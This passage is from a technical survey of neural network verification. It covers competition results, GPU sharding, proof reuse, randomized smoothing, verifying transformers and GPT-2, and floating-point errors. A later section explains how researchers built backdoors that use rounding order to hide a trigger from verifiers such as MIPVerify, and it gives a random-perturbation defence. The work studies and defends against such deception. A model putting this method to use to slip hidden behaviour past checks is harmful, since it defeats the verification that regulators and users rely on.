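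Vibecheck, a verifier that an AI agent built in two months, nearly matches α,β-CROWN, which several universities have developed for years. AI agents can therefore greatly reduce the work of building a good verifier, but they have not yet made larger networks verifiable. Vibecheck solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only one main-track benchmark, TinyImageNet, where it solved one more. Most of Vibecheck's components were already public, and its developers could test each version on the competition's benchmarks.

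### What the percentages measure

The 80% result on CIFAR-100 understates the share of pictures that α,β-CROWN would settle in an unfiltered sample, because the benchmark's designers removed the pictures that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some pictures with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to catch unsound tools. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way.

The certified-training benchmark is even more selective. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six MTL-IBP networks from the previous section. For each network, he then drew two questions that took less than 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN had therefore already failed to answer 30 percent of the benchmark's questions in its standard configuration. In the competition,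 α,β-CROWN had an average of six minutes per question and solved 38 of the 60.

Tuning, by contrast, raises the scores. Teams know the benchmarks in advance and choose their tools' settings, and some use a different procedure for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, say they adapt their solver to each problem. α,β-CROWN's developers publish a separate competition version and advise people to use the main version for anything else. An engineer with a new network and no experience of these tools would probably get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning, so its 78.2% may be a better guide to what such a user would get. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future competitions.

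Kaulen entered SuperSimple to measure how much a very basic method can do. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It never splits cases, and it ran on a machine without a GPU. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. An advanced verifier therefore helps mostly with proving robustness, since a standard attack already finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds.

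SuperSimple's results also show which benchmarks no longer separate good tools from simple ones. It solved 149 of the 150 malware problems and came within five instances of the best tools on CORA. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as expected after the filtering. On the certified-training benchmark, it found all 11 known counterexamples but no proofs.

Progress on the harder image benchmarks has been slow. In its original tests, BICCOS proved 125 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks and 140 of the TinyImageNet network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, which includes BICCOS, proved 127 and 139. The images and hardware may have differed between the tests, so these small changes mean little.

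### The cost of the remaining cases

A complete evaluation on the certified-training benchmark also now takes a lot of computing time. In Kaulen's measurements, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, and these failed attempts alone add up to almost 35 days.

| Data and L∞ radius | Unsolved, CNN-7 | Unsolved, wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
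| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 networks at the larger radius have far fewer unsolved cases. This fits their training, which put much more weight on interval bounds and had a larger effect here than the radius. An attack also quickly finds counterexamples for many of their images.

At 2/255, the unsolved cases make it impossible to say which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The share of images classified correctly and robustly is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one, where each lower bound is the certified accuracy. A developer who chose by certified accuracy would pick the ordinary network, perhaps only because it is easier to verify. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training.

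### Splitting one verification over several GPUs

GPU memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. A verifier running on a GPU has to store the network's weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds and, for α-CROWN, a slope for each unstable neuron. Companies that train large models use techniques that split the memory load across many GPUs. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two of these techniques to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN and tested them on two GPUs.

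Tensor parallelism splits the weights and the bound coefficients across GPUs, and each GPU does part of every multiplication. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, though, exact limits on the hidden neurons would require constant communication between the GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for these limits instead, which made the bounds much looser. On the deepest of three digit classifiers, the bounds differed from the single-GPU ones by up to 792, so they were still sound but too loose to be useful for a proof.

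Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Each GPU collects a layer's complete weight matrix before working on that layer, then deletes the parts that belong to the other GPU. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide, fully connected networks.

This saving disappeared in branch and bound, where the verifier handles thousands of cases at once and needs separate slopes for each. One of the digit classifiers has only 1.5 MB of weights, but its slopes took up about 1.5 GB with batches of 4,096 cases. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved nothing, and communication added about 4 MB to peak memory. The same happened with a CIFAR-100 network with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. To verify larger networks completely, developers would have to divide the slopes, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin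 leave to future work.

### Composing and reusing proofs

A verifier could also save memory by proving a property in stages, loading only part of the network at a time. In this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, one proof establishes a condition on the values at a middle layer, and another assumes that condition to derive the final property.

In the worked network at ε = 1, the first stage could prove that h1 and h2 are never negative and that h1 + h2 ≤ 2. The second stage could then prove from this condition alone, without using x1 and x2, that the margin is at least 0.5. The difficulty is choosing the condition. If the first stage passes on only the separate limits, 0 to 2 for each neuron, the second stage can prove only that the margin is at least −1.5. Duong, Shriver and colleagues, some of whom also develop NeuralSAT, apply this kind of reasoning to networks in *Compositional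 Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2026).

Once a verifier has completed the part of a proof that covers a network's later layers, it can reuse that result for other inputs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when this saves time. The verifier stores a template, a box of values at a middle layer for which the rest of the proof is already complete. For a new query, it computes bounds up to that layer and can stop there if they lie inside the box.

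For the worked network, a template could be the region where h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1.2. Class A wins everywhere in this region because h1 + h2 is at most 2.4. On the L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around (0.3, 0.3), h1 lies between 0 and 1.2 and h2 between 0 and 0.6. Both ranges fit inside the template, so the ball needs no further proof.

If every layer takes the same time, Das and colleagues' estimate of the speed-up is

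1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer, ρ is the share of questions that match a template, and c is the relative cost of building and checking templates. With seven layers, a template after the third and a match rate of 80%, the speed-up is 1.84 if c is negligible. A template in an early layer would save more of the work, but fewer questions match there.

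Unstable neurons limit the match rate. If a neuron is unstable in a new question, it must also be unstable in any template that contains the neuron's range. A template that covers many different questions therefore includes the unstable neurons of all of them, and eventually becomes too loose for the verifier to complete the rest of the proof.

Das and colleagues tested reuse on attacks that may change any three pixels of an image to any value. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 80 million such combinations. The verifiers they built on, Calzone and CoverD, check larger groups of pixels instead, because robustness to changes in 100 pixels implies robustness to changes in any three of them. This still leaves up to 75,000 related questions per image. An older reuse method always places its template at layers 2 and 3. FastCert, the program by Das and colleagues, tries 200 sample questions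 for each image, then chooses the template's layers or switches reuse off. The table shows some results with DeepZ bounds and Calzone's questions. A speed below 1 means that reuse slowed verification.

| Network | Matches, fixed layers | Speed, fixed layers | Matches, FastCert | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large network with certified training against patches | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
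| Digits, PGD training | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the older method. Reuse can halve the time needed to answer many similar questions about a suitably trained network. The benefit also depends on the data. With ordinary training, FastCert made verification 1.34 times faster on a digit classifier but found no matches on the CIFAR-10 network in the last row. All the networks in these tests had fewer than 10,000 neurons.

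### Randomized smoothing

All the methods so far analyse the network's layers, so they need more computation as the network becomes larger and more complex. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works with much larger models. However, its guarantee applies to a modified classifier and has a small chance of being wrong.

The modified classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose the network chooses class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above ½. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input within an L2 distance of

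R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so with σ = 0.5 a share of 97.7% gives a radius of 1.

The proof is based on the worst network consistent with p. Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies with it. The share of class A falls fastest if the network assigns A to everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, and another class to everything on the other side. For such a network, the share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ exactly when d = R. Class A therefore keeps its majority in any network with the same p as long as d < R.

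For the worked network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, 99.36% of the noisy copies are classified as A, and the formula gives a radius of 1.245, which happens to be very close to the original network's true L2 radius of 1.25. With σ = 1, more of the noisy copies land in class B's region, so class A's share drops to 86.7% and the radius to 1.11.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample, usually 100,000 noisy copies, and uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. In the example with σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius to about 1.22. Sampling also caps R at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit on p is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

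Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with about 25 million parameters, which they trained on noisy images. The table gives the best noise level for each radius.

| L2 radius | σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 2019 result is still well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached in 2026 with deterministic certificates. Later work greatly improved smoothing. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. They reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 without retraining either model.

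The chance of error comes only from estimating p. If the lower limit on p is correct, the certificate covers every input in the ball, including those an attacker would choose. This is stronger than a guarantee about randomly chosen inputs, such as the one NNV gives in a mode for large networks. That mode uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses samples to estimate where most outputs will fall. The guarantee is probabilistic, so rare counterexamples can remain.

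But a smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so an operator has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network many times for each prediction. The method also suits the L2 norm much better than L∞. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, and the largest L∞ ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 allows each value to change by only a third of a brightness level.

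## Can transformers and language models be verified?

The networks in the previous sections consist mostly of linear layers and ReLUs. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which also multiply together values computed from the input. Both factors of such a product vary with the input, so the bounds loosen much faster than they do for ReLUs. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

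### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each word or image patch. Its attention layers let each position collect information from the others. An attention layer multiplies every vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each position. With these as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the number of entries in a query. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score, the sum of the products of one position's query entries and another's key entries. Softmax turns a position's scaled scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

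weight_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The position's output is the average of all the values, using these weights. The layer therefore multiplies uncertain numbers twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

To bound a product xy, suppose that x lies between l and u, and y between l′ and u′. Neither x − l nor y − l′ can be negative, so (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound that is linear in x and y. The other three combinations work in the same way:

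| Starting point | Linear bound |
|---|---|
| (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l′·x + l·y − l·l′ |
| (u − x)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u′·x + u·y − u·u′ |
| (x − l)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u′·x + l·y − l·u′ |
| (u − x)(y − l′) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l′·x + u·y − u·l′ |

Each bound is a plane that touches the curved surface xy along two edges of the box. Its error at any point is the expression in the left column. The first bound's error is largest at the corner (u, u′), where it equals (u − l)(u′ − l′), the area of the box. Doubling the uncertainty in both factors therefore quadruples the largest error, whereas a ReLU's error only doubles when the uncertainty in its input doubles.

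A score adds up many such products. Suppose that queries and keys have 64 entries, each of which can move by r in either direction. Each product then has an error of up to 4r². The sum of 64 products, divided by √64, has an error of up to 32r², and softmax raises e to that power:

| r | Largest error in a scaled score | Resulting factor in e^s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.38 |
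| 0.2 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2,981 |

Softmax adds its own error to the bounds. With two positions whose scores both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, each attention weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If the scores lie between −2 and 2, each weight can be anything from 0.02 to 0.98, so the bounds barely restrict where the attention goes. Bounding each weight separately also discards the fact that the weights add up to 1. If the value at both positions is 1, the output is exactly 1, but these separate bounds allow anything from 0.04 to 1.96.

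Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely. Hybrid constrained zonotopes add linear constraints and binary variables, so they can describe non-convex sets. But existing versions need a mixed-integer solver to compute bounds, which takes exponential time.

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, usually layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the input, so a verifier must bound it too. If the numerator is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1, the result can be anywhere from 0.9 to 11. Researchers often avoid this wide range by changing the network. Liu and colleagues' standard test models leave out the division, so proofs about them do not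 apply to a transformer with ordinary layer normalisation.

### Better planes and more branching

A variant of the worked network shows how much the choice of planes matters. In this variant, class B scores h1·h2 instead of h1 + h2, and class A still scores 2.5. When both neurons are active, h1·h2 = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2², which is at most ε² on the L∞ ball around (0, 0). The network is therefore robust up to √2.5, or about 1.581. Both hidden neurons lie between 0 and 2ε, so the two upper planes are 2ε·h1 and 2ε·h2. Either plane alone gives an upper bound of 4ε² on class B's score, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

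Shi and colleagues, who introduced linear bounds for transformers in 2020, always used the same upper and lower plane for every product. DeepT, from 2021, used zonotopes. Liu and colleagues return to planes but combine the two on each side. The lower of two upper planes U1 and U2 is a tighter bound than either, and one can write it as

U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2).

This isn't linear, but replacing the ReLU with its lower line, with slope α between 0 and 1, gives the linear bound (1 − α)·U1 + α·U2. Every mixture of the two planes is sound, so a program can tune α for each product as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. In the example, α = ½ gives ε·(h1 + h2). With CROWN's upper lines for the two ReLUs, this is at most 3ε².

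Liu and colleagues also tried choosing α by CROWN's rule, which compares the upper and lower limits of the ReLU's input. Here that input is the difference between the two planes, which ranges from −A to A on a box of area A. The limits have equal magnitude, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either plane.

They tested both versions on ten classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, with 140 questions for each. They let the vector of one word move within an L1 ball and measured the largest radius each method could prove. On the one-layer models, tuning α made little difference compared with Shi and colleagues' planes. On six-layer models, it increased the provable radius by a factor of up to 3.6, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, by a factor of up to about 2.7. The gain grows with depth because errors from early layers widen the boxes in later ones.

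Tuning cannot remove the error completely, so a verifier may still need to split cases. One split makes a ReLU linear, but a product or an exponential is curved on every interval, so each split only reduces its error. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that extends branch and bound to such functions, can split the range of any quantity that enters a nonlinear step. For the example network, the provable radius rises as follows:

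| Method | Bound on h1·h2 | Provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, or one upper plane | 4ε² | 0.791 |
| Average of the two planes | 3ε² | 0.913 |
| The same, after splitting both ReLUs at zero | 2ε² | 1.118 |
| Best mixture, after also halving the range of x1 + x2 | 1.33ε² | 1.369 |
| Exact | ε² | 1.581 |

In the third row every ReLU is already linear, so a verifier that split only ReLUs would have to stop there.

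### Two small vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team built a competition benchmark from two vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and treat each patch like a word. They made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, according to Ladner and colleagues. After training, batch normalisation divides by constants, which makes it linear.

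| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Training | PGD attacks at 2/255 | PGD attacks at 1/255, with a small interval term |
| Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Each network in the benchmark has about 70,000 parameters and is tested on 100 pictures. A verifier has 100 seconds per picture to determine whether the network's prediction stays the same throughout the L∞ ball of radius 1/255 around that picture. The benchmark's designers removed pictures for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts and those that a basic CROWN-like method could prove robust.

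In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, answered "holds" on all 200. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of it because the designers removed the known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "holds" could get full marks. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Without a separate check of ACT's proofs, α,β-CROWN's 61.5% is the safer figure for what verifiers can do on these networks.

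The number of inputs matters here too. Another benchmark uses networks, including vision transformers, that generate a picture of a car and estimate its distance. These networks have 0.5 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems.

### What is a small change to a text?

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but words are discrete, so text needs a different definition of a small change. One option is to allow only certain substitutions, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The set of permitted texts is then finite. If at most one word of a 20-word sentence can change and every word has four synonyms, there are 81 possible sentences, including the original, and running the network on all of them determines whether it is robust to these changes. If all the words can change at once, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sentences.

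*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a verifier limited to running the model may have to try every permitted text, because the last one could be the only exception. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 127 trillion three-token texts. The paper concludes that the permitted texts must have a structure that a verifier can exploit. For example, they could form a regular language, which is a set that a finite-state machine can recognise.

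The other option is to perturb the embeddings, which are the vectors a language model first turns tokens into. Liu and colleagues use a ball around the embedding of one word, and a proof covers every synonym whose embedding lies inside. Ordinary bound propagation works on such a region, but the region need not correspond to real changes in the text. A vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, so nearly every point in the ball represents no word. A small ball may contain only the original word and exclude a good synonym.

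The safeNLP benchmark uses regions intended to reflect how the wording of a sentence can vary. One of its two datasets covers questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other covers medical queries. Each region starts with a sentence that the classifier should recognise. Variants of that sentence come from automatic changes to characters and words and from paraphrases written by a language model. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each complete sentence into a vector. The verifier then checks the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the vectors of all the variants.

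In 2026, the best tools verified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and Sentence-BERT may not produce that list from any sentence. Finding counterexamples in 61% of the boxes therefore does not show that a user could fool 61% of these classifications.

A "holds" answer is valid for every generated variant, whether or not the rest of the box contains real sentences, but new paraphrases can fall outside the box. Suppose a box came from 20 variants and its 30 coordinates varied independently. Another variant from the same source would have a 2 in 21 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one coordinate, and only about a 5% chance of landing inside the box. With 100 variants, the chance of landing inside would be 55%. Real coordinates are probably not independent, which would raise both percentages, but a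 user may also write in ways that the generator never does. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and takes the output of Sentence-BERT as given.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the benchmark, compared different shapes for the region. On the medical data, using the study's best network, α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of rotated boxes, while CORA verified 55.73% of zonotopes. Both the shape and the verifier differed, so the result does not show that boxes are better. Casadio and colleagues expect zonotopes to do better still with stronger verifiers, because zonotopes fit the variants more closely. A closer fit excludes more empty space, but it can also exclude more of the paraphrases that nobody generated.

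### Proofs about GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to the full GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. GPT-2 scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it continues the text. The property to be verified is that the highest-scoring token stays the same when the text's embeddings vary within a radius ε.

Bounding all 50,257 scores precisely would take too much computation, so the method directly compares the leading token with the tokens that score closest to it, using a list of 20 tokens. It describes their scores with the same zonotope symbols, so their shared variation cancels when one is subtracted from another. For the remaining tokens, it uses a Lipschitz bound on how far any score can rise. This bound is crude but sufficient for tokens that start far behind the leader. The tests used 50 samples for each radius. The method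 also checks BERT-tiny, a two-layer classifier with 4.4 million parameters, on texts of eight tokens.

Other researchers also use zonotopes to verify language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA for verification that is sound but incomplete, as is usual for methods that scale to large networks. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen introduced ZonoGPT, which they describe as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

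*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives three reasons against training a language model to have a small Lipschitz constant, as LipNeXt does for images. The constant applies to changes in embeddings rather than changes in text, and the bounds become more pessimistic with every layer. A small constant also prevents sharp attention, in which a position takes nearly all its information from one other position, and models need this to carry out algorithms. LipNeXt's results weaken the second reason, since its orthogonal layers keep the product of the constants small, but they do not affect the other two.

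### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods so far treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned, could make proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that had learned to return the largest of several numbers. They proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs, which differs from robustness around one input.

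With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences, so a computer can simply try them all. An explanation can replace most of this work. Suppose that the network gives a number t the attention score 5t and copies whatever receives the most attention. If the largest number appears once, every other number scores at least 5 less, so the largest receives at least

1 / (1 + 3·e^(−5)) = 98%

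of the attention. This single calculation covers every such sequence.

A trained network follows such a rule only approximately. If each score can differ from 5t by up to 1, the guaranteed gap falls from 5 to 3 and the guaranteed share of attention to 87%. If each can differ by up to 3, the guaranteed share falls to 11% and the proof fails, even if the network always answers correctly. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated, and a short proof has to assume they all act in the worst direction.

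Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by studying one input, but the explanation may fail on others. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* first proves that a finding about attention holds throughout a region around the input, then extends the same bounds to the network's output.

### Open-ended generation

Each GPT-2 certificate covers one output token. If a program always outputs the highest-scoring token, a chain of 200 certificates would prove that a 200-token answer stays the same throughout the region. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answer can change even when the highest-scoring token doesn't. The region also includes only inputs with the same number of tokens as the original, so it excludes prompts to which an attacker has added a paragraph of instructions, however large ε is.

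Harmful content raises a more basic difficulty, because a verifier needs an exact condition to check and nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A rule that forbids particular words is easy to write, but a model can give dangerous instructions without using them. Researchers could train a second network to classify the answers and verify both networks together, as they do with image generators, but the proof would then depend on the second network classifying answers correctly. This approach would also require bounds that stay tight over hundreds of generated tokens, in models more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2.

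## Does a proof about the mathematics hold for the program that runs?

Most verifiers treat a network's inputs and weights as real numbers and its additions and multiplications as exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, counts α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among them. The program that runs the network usually uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds after nearly every operation. If the exact margin at some input is smaller than the accumulated rounding error, the program may return a different class from the one in the proof.

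### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give a short example in the 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 decimal digits. Adding from left to right,

10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰

gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. The same numbers in the order 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 give 2020. Software libraries and processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

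The worked network shows how rounding can break a proof. In the 32-bit format, the largest number below 1.25 is about 1.24999988. With this value as ε, the exact smallest margin is about 0.00000024, so the network is robust and an exact verifier will prove it. At the input (1.24999988, 1), which lies in the ball, a 32-bit program computes:

| Operation | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
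| h1 = x1 + x2 | 2.24999988 | 2.25 |
| h2 = x1 − x2 | 0.24999988 | 0.24999988 |
| h1 + h2 | 2.49999988 | 2.5 |

Between 2 and 4, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.00000024 apart. Both sums in the table that need rounding fall exactly halfway between two of these numbers, and the standard rounding rule rounds both up. Class B therefore ties with class A, which makes this input a counterexample. If the program computes the margin as (2.5 − h1) − h2, it gets 0.00000012, and class A wins. For this network, the program is robust at every smaller 32-bit value of ε.

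### Proved networks that fail

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such edge cases on trained networks. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with L∞ radii of 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They took a test image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until the proof barely succeeded. MIPVerify then supplied an input in the ball whose margin was close to the minimum. They changed that input's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time, keeping it inside the ball, until rounding errors changed the class.

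They tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset, with five standard ways of computing the convolutional layers. The table gives the number of pictures for which they found a counterexample to the proof.

| Method of computing convolutions | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
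| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In total, 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. Jia and Rinard chose pictures for which the proof had almost no margin, so this is not the failure rate to expect on ordinary pictures.

Loose bounds provide some protection against false proofs. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about the darkened digits. But Jia and Rinard could also get false proofs from CROWN when they were free to design the network. Verifiers often save time by merging neurons that are always active into the next layer, and the merged weights round differently from the program's weights.

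Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the verifier MIPVerify. Their network contains a neuron that in effect adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The running program adds the 1 last, so rounding does not remove it. The optimisers that MIPVerify uses add the terms in a different order and rounding removes the 1, so MIPVerify calculates that the neuron always outputs zero. Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as a switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers. In their digit classifier, whenever the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network returns the next digit instead of its normal answer.

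At a radius of 0.1, every picture has such a version in its ball, so the true share of pictures with a counterexample is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor. A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but the attacker can spread the multiplication over many layers. Weights of about 6.5 in each of 20 layers, or about 2.1 in each of 50, multiply to a factor of about 2⁵⁴.

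Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value before verification. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The two huge terms no longer cancelled exactly, so about half the time the backdoor switched off permanently. When it stayed active, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of test pictures. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

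Certificates from Lipschitz constants usually understate the true radius, and Murray tested whether this margin is large enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray used a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and three networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. False certificates existed for all three networks, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

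The result changed when Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This leaves the exact scores almost unchanged but greatly increases the rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but an attack found counterexamples for 24 of these. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing pictures and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

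The same trick works on the worked network if class B's score is written as (h1 + h2 + 50,000,000) − 50,000,000. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so the smallest margin at ε = 1.1 is still 0.3. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 50 million are 4 apart. At (1.1, 0), the program rounds 50,000,002.2 up to 50,000,004, gives class B a score of 4 instead of 2.2, and returns the wrong class. If a machine adds h1 and h2 to the large number one at a time, rounding removes both and class B scores 0.

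An attacker can therefore make a network's behaviour depend on the machine that runs it. Murray describes backdoors that respond to the order of summation or the arithmetic precision and need no pattern in the input. A verifier that checks the network as defined in exact arithmetic can miss these backdoors, even if its own calculations are free of error.

Rounding is a small problem for a network that comes from a trustworthy source and runs in 32-bit arithmetic, where it mostly affects borderline proofs. It is a serious problem when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, as might happen if a regulator used verification to approve products.

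### Judging borderline counterexamples

The verification competition ran into rounding in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not when the organisers replayed them on another. They therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly in the organisers' run, while the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. An accepted counterexample proves any tool that answered "holds" wrong, so the tolerance changed how many errors each tool had made:

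| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

All the additional errors were "holds" answers that had counted as correct without the tolerance. SobolBox estimates bounds from samples, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. For the other tools, the table does not show whether the proofs or the counterexamples were wrong, because either could explain a near miss in a rounded calculation.

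A tolerance can also make two contradictory answers count as correct. In the worked network at ε = 1.24996, the exact smallest margin is 0.00008, so "holds" is correct. If the rules allow each input value to exceed its limit by 0.0001, another tool can submit (1.25006, 0), which is outside the original ball but inside the slightly larger one that the tolerance allows. Class B scores 2.50012 there and wins, so the organisers also accept "violated".

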